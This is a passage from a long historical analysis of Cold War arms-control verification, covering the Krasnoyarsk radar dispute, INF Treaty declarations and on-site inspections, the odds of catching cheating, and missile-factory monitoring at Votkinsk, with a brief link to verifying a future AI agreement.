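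Hoffman calls this dubious because Shevardnadze had signed the memo of November 1987. The criticism is fair, but the memo does not prove that he knew the whole truth. Its signatories never plainly conceded a violation, and they put the word in quotation marks. But they dismissed "all other" American accusations as untrue, which suggests that they saw this one differently. Katayev had written his candid note almost a year earlier, but it is unclear whether Shevardnadze had read it.

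Dismantling began in the spring of 1990, almost seven years after the radar's discovery. An American source said that evidence of the work had appeared only in recent days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*. Gorbachev wanted a new treaty on long-range weapons far more than his predecessors had wanted to give up the radar, so the American refusal to sign one gave him a strong reason to settle. His wider change of policy probably mattered at least as much.

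### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet Union, in turn, objected to the United States replacing its old warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England with large phased-array models. The new Thule radar began operating in 1987, and construction at Fylingdales started in 1989. Soviet officials argued that Article VI(b) allowed a new warning radar only on the edge of a country's own territory, and neither site was in the United States.

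American officials answered that the treaty had accepted the existing radars and that a government could modernize them. Viktor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, pointed out that none of the five radars at the two sites in 1972 was phased-array. He said the Americans could legally have built the new ones in Connecticut or Washington. When Shevardnadze asked whether the radar at Thule was phased-array, Shultz said he could not describe it, and Colin Powell, the national security adviser, called the question irrelevant.

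The Soviet objection to the new American radars had some basis in the treaty. The agreed statement treated powerful phased-array radars as a special category and allowed them for early warning only where Article VI did. The treaty's article on modernization covered missile defenses and their components, but only "subject to the provisions of this Treaty", so it could not easily override the rule on location. The Americans could still argue that replacing a radar at an existing site was different from deploying one at a new site. Their own negotiators disagreed. Gerard Smith, who had led the delegation, thought the new radars were probably violations, while Sidney Graybeal, the former commissioner, defended them. The Soviet reading seems the better one, though the text is less clear about these radars than about Krasnoyarsk.

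The American radars were less worrying in practice because they were far from the United States and could have done little to help defend its cities. Soviet officials also had an obvious bargaining motive for complaining, though their complaint could still have been correct. They first raised the matter after the Americans had asked about Krasnoyarsk, and then offered to trade one complaint for the other.

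The United States also handled access badly. Shevardnadze offered to drop the subject if Soviet experts could visit Thule and found no violation. Shultz replied that "what you see is not as important as what we say". He meant, correctly, that a visit could not settle a legal argument, but American officials would hardly have accepted the same answer about Krasnoyarsk. The United States agreed to Soviet visits to both sites in February 1990.

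### How dangerous the radar was

The radar was a clear violation but posed little military danger. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency before Burns, said in 1985 that Soviet noncompliance had not yet harmed American security. The radar was large, fixed and undefended, so an attacker could have destroyed it early in a war. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could also have blinded it.

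The Krasnoyarsk radar would not have been very precise, either. A radar's beam width, in radians, is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. Podvig gives a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 meters for this type of radar and a receiver 80 meters across, so the beam would have been about 20 kilometers wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometers. For the radar that directed Moscow's missile defense, he gives a wavelength of about one centimeter and a receiver 16 meters across, so its beam would have been about 600 meters wide at the same distance. Operators can locate an object more exactly than the beam width, but the difference between the two radars is still large. The Krasnoyarsk radar could have helped point other radars toward targets, as Gershwin said, but it was badly suited to guiding interceptors itself.

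Even for early warning, the radar's value was modest. Podvig argues that the only American missiles able to exploit the northeastern gap were on submarines in the Pacific, and they were not accurate enough for a disarming first strike. The Soviet Union therefore broke an important treaty for a small military benefit. The Soviet papers are consistent with the view of one American official, who said in 1985 that Soviet planners could have obeyed the treaty at somewhat higher cost and concluded that obeying it had been a low priority for them.

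### Whether it was part of a larger plan

The Reagan administration's most serious charge was that the radar might be part of a plan for a nationwide defense. As evidence, it cited the "totality" of Soviet activities, including building other new warning radars and moving parts from a test-range radar to the city of Gomel. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci* states that the radar could provide a key element of such a defense.

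The suspicion was reasonable in 1983. Podvig believes that the first Soviet warning radars, from the 1960s, were probably meant mainly to support Moscow's missile defense. But the Krasnoyarsk radar's location and design were equally consistent with early warning, and the other new warning radars stood on the border, where the treaty allowed them. One illegal radar, even considered together with legal activities, did not show what Soviet leaders intended.

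Later evidence strongly suggests that the Soviets were not preparing a nationwide defense. In their secret 1987 memo, Soviet leaders told the Central Committee that the charge was false. They had less reason to mislead the Central Committee than to mislead the Americans, though they were far from frank about Krasnoyarsk in the same memo. They also considered giving up the radar in return for a longer commitment to the treaty, which a government planning to break out of it would have had little reason to seek.

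Russia eventually closed the northeastern gap with a new warning radar near Yeniseysk, close to the Krasnoyarsk site. The United States had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty in 2002, which ended the restriction on sites. The new radar went on full duty in December 2017, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2017). Construction had begun in 2013 or 2014, and the radar was working in a limited way by the end of 2016. The radar at Pechora had taken about nine years. If the old rule were still in force, the other side would get perhaps three years' notice of an inland radar built this quickly, even if a satellite photographed it on the first day of work.

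## Declared data and on-site inspections under the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, gave American inspectors the right to visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet inspectors the right to visit 31 American sites in the United States and Western Europe. The three congressmen who toured the Krasnoyarsk radar three months earlier had been guests of the Soviet government, which could have turned them away. Under the treaty, each government first declared what it had and where, and the other then sent inspectors to check.

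The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. NATO worried most about the SS-20, which the Soviet Union began deploying in 1977. It carried three warheads, and it was easy to move and hide because it traveled on a 12-wheeled truck. In response, NATO stationed American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, and offered to remove them if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles.

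### Moscow accepts inspectors

The Soviet Union first accepted foreign inspectors in the Stockholm Document of September 1986, an agreement on military exercises. According to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, any of the 35 signatories could send four officers to inspect an exercise of more than 17,000 troops, and the host could not refuse. Governments used this right only five times in 1987, but they had established the principle of on-site inspection.

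At the Reykjavik summit, a month after Stockholm, Gorbachev agreed that the two sides would exchange data, watch each other destroy missiles and inspect whatever remained. But according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a staff paper for the Senate, his negotiators were still reluctant in December 1986 to discuss how foreigners would observe a missile being destroyed. They set out their position on verification only in June and July 1987. On July 22 Gorbachev told an Indonesian newspaper that he would accept a worldwide ban on the missiles.

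The staff paper credits American persistence and allied unity for the Soviet change of course. Gorbachev also had a strong military reason to agree, since the ban would remove the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet territory within minutes. But he had accepted inspection in principle nine months before he accepted the ban, so inspection was probably more than a last-minute concession to secure it. His foreign minister, Shevardnadze, later wrote that openness was a condition of any progress, and that nobody had complained of inspectors compromising their security.

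### Washington retreats from "anywhere, anytime"

The United States had asked for on-site inspection for more than 30 years. In March 1987 it proposed short-notice visits to "suspect sites", meaning any place in either country where the other side thought banned missiles might be. Once the Soviet Union seemed likely to agree to intrusive inspection, American officials had to consider that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American plants and onto private property. After July 1987 they decided that a more limited right than "anywhere, anytime" access would serve the country's interests better.

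In a December 1987 speech, reproduced in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze said that only unlimited inspections with no right of refusal offered any hope of guaranteeing that the Soviets had hidden no missiles, but that giving Soviet inspectors the same access "is not in our own interests". The Joint Chiefs of Staff were uneasy even about Soviet visits to declared bases, which was one reason officials put the new inspection agency in the Defense Department.

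Officials also argued, correctly in general, that a complete ban needed less inspection than a ceiling, but this does not fully explain the retreat. A right to visit suspect sites is meant to find missiles hidden in undeclared places, and a ban does not make those places easier to find. The prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories probably mattered at least as much. American officials in 1987 worried, as Khrushchev had, though less strongly, about what else inspectors might learn.

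### Why a ban is easier to check than a ceiling

At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed limiting each side to 100 warheads on intermediate-range missiles, which for the Soviet Union meant 33 SS-20s in Asia. Under that limit, an American satellite photograph of an SS-20 in a Siberian forest would not have proved a violation, because the missile could have been one of the 33. Analysts would have needed evidence of 34 mobile missiles at the same time, whereas under a ban, evidence of one is enough.

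A permitted missile force also makes secret missiles easier to hide. The Soviet Union would have needed to flight-test its 33 missiles, train crews and maintain bases, and any secret missiles could have shared the crews, spare parts and test results. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency notes that the treaty could not ban production or flight tests as long as some missiles were to remain. Eliminating all the missiles slowly would have caused the same difficulty. The Soviet Union wanted five years to destroy its missiles, and both armies would have kept testing theirs for reliability in the meantime. When the Soviet Union agreed to three years, the negotiators could ban tests and production outright.

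Nitze argued that a hidden SS-20 force would gradually lose its value because the Soviets could not test the missiles, train troops to fire them or maintain bases without American intelligence noticing. He wanted stricter inspection for START, including visits to suspect sites, because START would limit weapons without banning them.

His argument works for weapons that need visible upkeep. It is weaker for the first year or two, when missiles would still fly without testing, and it fails if a permitted weapon resembles the banned one. Late in the talks, the Soviet Union revealed that the first stage of the banned SS-20 looked much like that of the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile that had been disputed under SALT II. The negotiators added permanent monitoring outside the factory at Votkinsk that assembled both. The Soviet Union also agreed to open the roofs of SS-25 garages up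 to six times a year, within six hours of an American request, and to bring the missiles out so that satellites could photograph them.

### The declaration

The treaty's data memorandum listed every missile, launcher and major piece of support equipment, with its location. For each site it gave coordinates and a diagram showing the boundary of the area inspectors could search. It also gave the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile, stage by stage, with photographs. The two governments updated the figures when the treaty took effect on June 1, 1988, and every six months afterward.

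Declaring its own missile data was a large step for the Soviet government, which had let American negotiators supply the figures for Soviet forces in the SALT talks. At the signing in December, the Soviet Union declared 1,836 missiles and the United States declared 859. In the June update, they declared 1,846 and 846.

The declared dimensions of missiles and launchers determined where inspectors could search. Inspectors could open any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item, but nothing smaller. Overstating an item's size could therefore have put a hiding place off limits. In May 1988 Shultz and Shevardnadze agreed that one team from each country would take its own measurements. Commander John Williams, an American naval officer, led a team to six Soviet sites, where it measured one missile and one launcher of each type, chosen at random. American inspectors used Williams's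 figures from then on. The United States had spent 14 years without comparable reference data for Soviet nuclear tests.

### Five kinds of inspection

| Inspection | When | What inspectors did | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | July and August 1988 | Counted the items at each declared site | 10 inspectors, 24 hours |
| Elimination | Until May 1991 | Watched the destruction of missiles and equipment | Up to 20 inspectors |
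| Close-out | Within 60 days of notice that a site had closed | Confirmed that all banned activity had stopped | 10 inspectors, 24 hours |
| Short-notice | Up to 13 years | Checked current and former sites for banned items | 10 inspectors, 24 hours, with a yearly quota |
| Portal monitoring | Up to 13 years | Watched what left one factory in each country | Up to 30 resident inspectors |

Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Inspectors could choose any site on the other side's list, including closed ones, except former missile factories. They could not inspect sites that were not on the list.

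The host country gave 30 days' notice of eliminations, and the visiting inspectors gave 72 hours' notice of their arrival. Crews burned or blew up most ballistic missiles and sawed cruise missiles lengthwise. The Soviet Union also wanted to destroy some missiles by launching them. American negotiators objected at first because data from the flights could have helped keep a secret force reliable. They accepted up to 100 launches in the first six months on condition that the missiles sent back no telemetry except what range safety required. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union launched 72.

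The treaty did not require either side to destroy warheads. Each side removed and kept a missile's nuclear device and guidance system before sending the missile to the elimination site. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, complained that the Soviet Union could put the warheads on other missiles. Carlucci, by then defense secretary, answered that this would take redesign and testing, and that nobody could practically destroy the nuclear material. American negotiators had also seen serious difficulties in verifying the destruction of warheads, so they settled for destroying the missiles, which they could watch.

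### One inspection, hour by hour

A short-notice inspection of a Soviet missile base began with a message between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow connected by a direct satellite link. At least 16 hours before the inspectors landed, the Americans sent the names of the inspectors and aircrew and their arrival time, but did not say which base they would inspect.

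The American team landed at Moscow, or at Ulan-Ude for sites in the east. Soviet escorts met the inspectors at the aircraft and stayed with them for the whole visit. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader named the site to be inspected. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, so both countries used military or government aircraft. American planners had found that scheduled airlines could not meet the deadline and that chartering planes would cost more than $50 million a year.

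At the base, the commander spent about an hour explaining the site diagram, the number of declared items present and any safety hazards. The inspectors then had 24 hours to inspect the site. The two team leaders could agree to extend this by eight hours, but none did in the first three years.

An American team carried simple equipment: tape measures, a plumb line, portable scales, flashlights, compasses, seals that showed tampering and two Polaroid cameras. It could also bring a radiation detector to some converted bases. An inspector who saw something puzzling, such as a building missing from the diagram, asked the senior escort to explain it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the inspector could ask for a photograph. An escort took it with the inspectors' camera, making one print for each side, and the team attached its print to the report.

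The first American inspection was a baseline visit, but the team still named its site after landing and had the same deadlines. Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley's team flew from Frankfurt to Moscow on July 1, 1988, waited out the four hours and named the SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in Byelorussia. Soviet escorts flew the team there and took it to the base by bus. The inspection began at 4:01 a.m. local time on July 2. Kelley declared it finished about eight hours later, having seen the whole site. His report, in English and Russian, listed the missiles, launchers and equipment the team had counted. He and the Soviet escort leader, Colonel Ivan Abrosimov, signed two copies, and the team returned to Moscow the same day.

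Under this timetable, Soviet officials had at least 20 hours' notice that an inspection was coming, but the staff of a particular base had at most about ten hours' notice that inspectors were coming there. In that time, a crew willing to break the rules could have driven a truck-mounted missile away, but could not have removed the shelters or other traces of a working missile unit. A satellite might also have spotted a convoy suddenly leaving the base.

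### Disputes and how the two sides settled them

The two governments dealt with many disagreements before the inspections began. In three meetings in the spring of 1988, their officials settled more than a hundred practical issues, from aircraft call signs to the inspectors' notebooks. The Senate delayed its final debate because of some differences over the meaning of the text. Negotiators clarified nine points in a diplomatic note in May, and the Senate then approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

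The Americans also held practice inspections at all 31 of their own sites that spring. Lieutenant Colonel Robert Yablonski, a senior escort, said it was in the country's interest to make its mistakes before the real inspections began.

Once the treaty was in force, officials in the two capitals decided which unresolved questions from inspection reports were worth pursuing and took those to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva. The commission resembled the Standing Consultative Commission but differed in two useful ways. Its delegates often had a signed report and a photograph, so they could argue about a specific object without revealing an intelligence source. Its discussions were private, but the documents recording its results were public unless both sides chose otherwise, the reverse of the SALT rule.

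The Commission spent much of its time on procedure. In December 1989 it produced a long memorandum on equipment, transport and the monitoring of the two factories. It included procedures for using radiation detectors at SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for SS-25s. The Americans had feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20, and the detectors let them check without opening every canister.

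### What the inspectors found and what it took

By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 declared missiles. The Soviet share was 1,846:

- 718 SS-12s
- 654 SS-20s
- 239 SS-23s
- 149 SS-4s
- 80 cruise missiles that had never entered service
- 6 SS-5s

The United States destroyed 443 cruise missiles, 234 Pershing IIs and 169 older Pershing IAs. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) also counts the inspections each side had made by June 1994, excluding the monitoring at the factories.

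| Inspection | By American teams | By Soviet and, later, Russian teams |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 117 | 34 |
| Elimination | 137 | 109 |
| Close-out | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 459 | 275 |

According to the short-notice figures, both sides used their whole quota, which by then was 20 visits a year for three years and 15 a year for another three. The Americans made far more close-out visits because the Soviet Union had four times as many sites to close.

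The baseline count went smoothly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items in the first 60 days, exactly the sum of the 5,349 items the Soviets declared and the 2,332 the Americans declared. The compilers may simply have added up the declared totals, but the official history also reports no significant shortage or surplus. Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard linguist who took part in 34 inspections, recalled that the Soviet hosts went out of their way to show the teams everything and took care to avoid mistakes.

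Early estimates were that the United States would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year for the inspections, while the entire Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had 188 people and a budget of $29 million. The new On-Site Inspection Agency started work in February 1988 with about 40 people in a borrowed office and had to be ready within five months. Harahan writes that it was soon seriously understaffed, especially in support and logistics. The treaty limited each side to 200 names on its list of short-term inspectors, and to 200 on each of the separate lists for factory monitors and aircrew.

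### What twenty inspections can catch

Twenty visits a year seems few for a country with 130 declared sites. To estimate the chance of catching a cheater, suppose that a country has 100 declared sites and inspectors visit 20 different ones, chosen at random, each year. If one site holds banned missiles, inspectors have a 20 percent chance of visiting it that year.

If five sites are cheating, inspectors miss all of them only if all five are among the 80 they do not visit. The chance of that is

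(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

so the chance of catching at least one is about 68 percent. Large-scale cheating is therefore much riskier than keeping a few missiles at one base. Time also favors the inspectors. A single site that cheats continuously has a 49 percent chance of a visit within three years, because 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. Over the treaty's full 13 years of declining quotas, the chance rises to about 87 percent.

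These figures assume that inspectors always find the missiles when they visit the right site, and that the hosts do not move the missiles during the nine hours' warning. If inspectors find them only 70 percent of the time, the yearly chance of catching one cheating site falls from 20 percent to 14 percent. However, real inspectors did not have to choose sites at random. They could go where satellite photographs or intercepted messages looked odd, which would improve their chances.

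Each side had a quota of 20 visits a year, but the Soviet Union had 130 sites and the United States had 31. American inspectors could therefore reach about 15 percent of Soviet sites annually, while Soviet inspectors could reach about 65 percent of American sites.

More importantly, the calculation applies only to declared sites. If the Soviet Union had hidden missiles in an unlisted warehouse, short-notice teams would have had no chance of finding them, even with a quota of 100 visits. A careful cheater would prefer such a warehouse, and inspectors had no right to visit the places in Eastern Europe where some undeclared SS-23s later turned up. Inspecting declared sites was still useful because it kept a cheater from using the places best equipped for missiles, which had shelters, trained crews and repair shops. Intelligence agencies still had to determine whether anything was hidden elsewhere.

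### How many SS-20s there were

American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about the number of SS-20s. A *New York City Tribune* article of February 4, 1988, now in the CIA file, gave the competing figures, relying on unnamed officials.

| Source | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1987 | 550 to 600 |
| Soviet declaration, December 1987 | 650 |
| CIA and State Department, revised | 700 |
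| Draft national intelligence estimate, early 1988 | 950 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 1,000 to 1,200 |

The agencies differed mainly over spare missiles, which satellites could not count. The Pentagon assumed at least one reload per launcher, which gave 800 to 900 missiles with field units, and added 200 to 300 in storage, for a total matching the DIA's range. Some DIA analysts had indications of as many as five missiles per launcher. The Soviet declaration, after its June update, listed 654 missiles and 509 launchers, or about 1.3 missiles per launcher.

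The CIA and the State Department treated the declaration as broadly honest because it listed more missiles than they had estimated, and a government planning to hide missiles would hardly declare more than its opponent had estimated. But Helms used a DIA estimate to charge that the Soviet Union was concealing 165 to 300 SS-20s and would be violating the treaty from its first day.

Neither the CIA nor the DIA had strong evidence. The CIA was right to count the high declaration, like the 1975 Soviet report on submarine launchers, in the Soviet Union's favor. But it raised its own estimate to 700 after seeing the Soviet number, so the revised figure was not an independent check. The DIA's estimate depended on an assumption about reloads that the declaration contradicted, and the DIA could not show which was wrong. Because estimates ranged from 550 to 1,200, a hidden force of 300 could easily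 have existed without anyone being able to prove it.

The newspaper also reported that Carlucci and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral William Crowe, pressed the DIA's director, Leonard Perroots, to lower his figure before the Senate voted. Perroots refused, saying that no new intelligence justified a change. If the report was accurate, the pressure was a mistake, because an estimate that officials adjust to fit a declaration cannot be used to check the declaration.

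The administration's better argument was that 300 hidden missiles would not matter much. Carlucci told senators that the Soviet Union could not test them and that they would soon become unreliable. One of the critics' own complaints also supported this argument, since they said the Soviet Union could aim its legal SS-25s at the targets the SS-20s had covered. If so, hiding SS-20s would have gained it little and put a valuable treaty at risk.

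American inspectors later confirmed that the Soviet Union had destroyed all 654 SS-20s it had declared. This could not settle the argument with Helms, which was about missiles the Soviet Union might not have declared.

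## Telling banned missiles from permitted ones at Votkinsk

The factory at Votkinsk, a city then closed to foreigners, had assembled the SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23 missiles, which the INF Treaty banned. It continued to assemble the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. From July 1988 American inspectors watched the factory gate to make sure no SS-20 left the plant as an SS-25. They had to do this without learning much about the SS-25, one of the newest weapons in the Soviet arsenal.

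### Two missiles that looked alike

The banned and permitted missiles were shipped in similar ways, in addition to having similar first stages. According to Harahan, each missile left the plant sealed in a canister inside a special railcar. The canisters were similar in size and weight, and the railcars were also similar.

| Feature | SS-20 (banned) | SS-25 (permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Two | Three |
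| Length of second stage | 2.87 meters | 3.07 meters |
| Warheads | Three | One |

The second stages differed by 20 centimeters, or about 7 percent. An inspector a few meters away could easily measure that, but the quarrel over the SS-25's throw-weight had shown how hard it was to measure small differences from outside the Soviet Union.

In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave as the first director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, General Roland Lajoie said the Soviet Union could have cheated by hiding an SS-20 in a sleeve made to look like an SS-25, "a missile inside of a missile". He admitted that the Soviets were unlikely to try this at the one place in the country where 30 Americans were permanently stationed.

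### At the factory gate

The resident inspectors kept watch day and night but had no right to enter the plant. The American compound covered about two and a half acres and stood 50 yards from the plant's main exit, beside the railway line. Inspectors also patrolled the plant's 4.7-kilometer perimeter. The plant was allowed only two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency.

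The inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, set out what happened to a shipment at the gate:

1. Before a large shipment arrived, the plant declared whether it contained a missile or stage at least as big and heavy as an SS-20 or its longest stage.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold such an item, they let it go.
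3. If a vehicle was big enough but supposedly carried no missile, the inspectors could look inside. The plant then had to show that any large container or covered object was not a banned missile.
4. If the vehicle carried a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and make an image of its contents.
5. Eight times a year, the inspectors could have a canister opened and measure the stages. The missile stayed in the canister.

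Inspection of most of the plant's traffic ended at the second step, so the inspectors learned only its size. The protocol also put the burden of proof on the plant. Colonel George Connell, one of the first American commanders at the site, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that the Soviets had to prove him wrong.

In the fifth step, inspectors had to confirm that the missile was not an SS-20 and that no more than one of its stages looked like a stage of a banned missile. The rule allowed one match because everyone knew the SS-25's first stage looked like the SS-20's, so the result depended on the second stage. But the third stage made the second hard to see from the open end of the canister, so the Americans were negotiating to insert a measuring instrument past the third stage.

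Opening eight canisters a year was a limited deterrent. Suppose the plant shipped 50 missiles a year and five were disguised SS-20s. If inspectors opened eight canisters at random, they would have about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one SS-20. If only one missile was disguised, the chance would fall to 16 percent.

The Americans therefore wanted to X-ray every missile with a machine called CargoScan. A cable would pull the railcar between an X-ray source and a detector, and inspectors would measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage from the image, which was enough to tell whether the missile was banned. But X-rays strong enough to pass through a railcar and a canister could also show part of the missile's interior, so the Soviet Union had reason to care how the Americans ran the machine and who kept the recordings.

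### The dispute of March 1990

The inspectors worked without CargoScan for the first 20 months. American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990, and the United States declared the machine ready in February.

Soviet officials disagreed and raised questions about the storage of the magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Justin Lifflander, a former Votkinsk inspector, adds in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that they worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the images might reveal. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and a December 1989 agreement already authorized both the machine and the procedures. The U.S. government was also under pressure at home, where Senator Helms and other opponents of the treaty were citing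 the delay as proof that the treaty could not be verified.

On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the gate. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into a building in the American compound, where they watched it together for eight days. Two American newspaper columnists wrote that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors. According to Lifflander, the guards carried rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while the inspectors threw a football around. The factory's managers were worried about the delay because the Defense Ministry fined them for late deliveries. They told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, for help with them.

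On the evening of March 9 the Soviets announced that the missile was leaving. Peterson protested and asked them to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, as expected of an SS-25. Two more missiles left the same day after only a manual inspection, according to the account published by the Federation of American Scientists. All three missiles left unscanned over American objections, and the inspectors saw inside only one canister.

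James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns without making the scans less useful. By the end of March the inspectors were scanning missiles. The Moscow Times reports that the United States classed the episode as an "ambiguity", not a violation.

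That was a sensible verdict. Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and procedures before scanning could start, so they had some grounds for holding out. They had much less excuse for shipping missiles while the two governments were still talking. The two unopened canisters added little to the risk of cheating, because every missile shipped since July 1988 had also left without a scan. The Americans had more to fear from a precedent that would have let the Soviet Union suspend an agreed check whenever it objected.

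### Counting warheads by their neutrons

The same problem arose at the SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union was converting for the SS-25. There, inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by their number of warheads. This was not possible at the factory, where the missiles did not yet have warheads. The nuclear material in a warhead gives off neutrons, some of which pass through the canister.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In summer 1989, Commander Williams, who had earlier measured the missiles themselves, took a team to one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s. The team recorded the fast neutrons coming from canisters of each type, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings. Later inspectors measured canisters from outside and compared the readings with these benchmarks. If a reading was within 50 percent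 of the SS-25 benchmark, they accepted the missile as permitted. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister.

A margin of 50 percent, though wide, was enough to distinguish one warhead from three identical ones, which would emit about three times as many neutrons. The actual warheads were not necessarily identical, so the benchmarks were necessary. The wide margin also allowed the use of a less precise detector, whose readings would reveal less about a warhead's design.

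An SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have passed the test. Inspectors had some protection against this trick because they also had the right to choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the detectors showed.

*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons. Sandia engineers had designed the detector. According to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, inspectors later used the same equipment under START and its successor to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were.

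### The Soviet post in Utah

The United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviet Union did not have to tell the two apart. The treaty still gave it the right to monitor a factory gate, and its inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. That right depended on production at Votkinsk. If, after two years, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile similar to a banned one, both sides would lose the right to monitor a factory.

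Hercules still made other rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The company had to put a two-mile double fence around the part of its complex that had made the Pershing motors. The Soviet inspectors had the right to install an X-ray machine but chose not to. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether an item was longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. The two governments reduced the length threshold to 3.25 meters in December 1989.

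### What a narrow check requires

The inspectors at Votkinsk, at the converted bases and in Utah all took one or two measurements and compared them with figures that both sides had accepted, to learn whether an item was banned. This protected most of the host's secrets, but it worked only because banned and permitted items differed in something an instrument could measure. If the SS-25's second stage had been the same length as the SS-20's, measuring it would have been pointless. The negotiators would have had to allow a much closer look at the missile, find another difference or restrict both types. The SALT II negotiators chose the last option for the silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

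The difference also has to be hard to remove. The Soviet Union could not add 20 centimeters to an SS-20's second stage without in effect designing a new missile, which it would then have had to flight-test in view of American radars. A coat of paint or a label on the canister would have been useless because a cheater could easily copy it.

The inspections at Votkinsk were also narrow. The protocol compared missiles with existing types of banned missile, so a new type with different dimensions might have passed, and inspectors at the gate learned nothing about other factories. Their presence mainly kept a cheater from using the plant that had the right tools and workers, which would have made a secret SS-20 program slower, more expensive and easier for intelligence agencies to notice. An AI agreement would need a difference between permitted and banned computing comparable to the one between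 permitted and banned missiles before inspectors could use the privacy-preserving checks on chips that Mauricio Baker recommends.

### Twenty-one years at the gate

Monitoring a factory gate took a lot of work. The inspecting side had to pay for its inspectors' housing, food, transport and medical care. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for the Hughes Technical Services Company, which had won a $1.8 million contract. They included engineers, linguists, medical staff and chefs. In January 1989 the U.S. Air Force flew in ten planeloads of equipment and furnishings at 38 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. The Soviet inspectors' apartments in Utah, with a swimming pool and a tennis court, cost $1.6 million.

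The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, and the Russians left Utah. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, which had taken effect in 1994, to count the mobile missiles that Russia was building. This was simple to do at the factory gate. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that such missiles are hard to find once they leave the factory, and that Russia could have prepared a breakout by secretly building extra ones.

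The last inspectors left on December 4, 2009, the day before START expired. Russia had insisted that the next treaty include no monitoring of missile factories, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009). By then the arrangement was one-sided because Russia was still building long-range missiles and the United States was not.

American officials blamed one another for the loss of monitoring at Votkinsk. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Obama administration officials had told Congress they were "stuck" with a deal made under President Bush. Paula DeSutter, who had run verification under Bush, answered that her side had only sent Russia a proposal, in 2008. The proposal left out Votkinsk because it would have limited warheads and not missiles, so there was no need to count every missile Russia made. She said the new administration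 could have added the monitoring back. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009) that this suggestion astonished him. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, told The Washington Times that Obama's officials could not have renegotiated.

DeSutter's reasoning was sound for the treaty she had proposed, but in July 2009 Obama and the Russian president, Dmitri Medvedev, agreed to limit missiles as well as warheads, so the count was still useful. Brookings' *The End of START, the End Game of START's Follow-On* (2009) suggests that the US government cared more about continuing to exchange telemetry and thought it could probably count the missiles another way. Woolf adds that the changes were meant to make verification cheaper and simpler.

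The new treaty, New START, took effect in 2011. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, it required each side to report within 48 hours when a missile or other treaty-limited item left a factory, rather than allowing inspectors at the gate. Satellites and inspectors at bases could still find a missile that Russia had failed to report. But the United States no longer counted the missiles itself as they left the factory, where they were easiest to count.

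## Violations that satellites and inspectors missed

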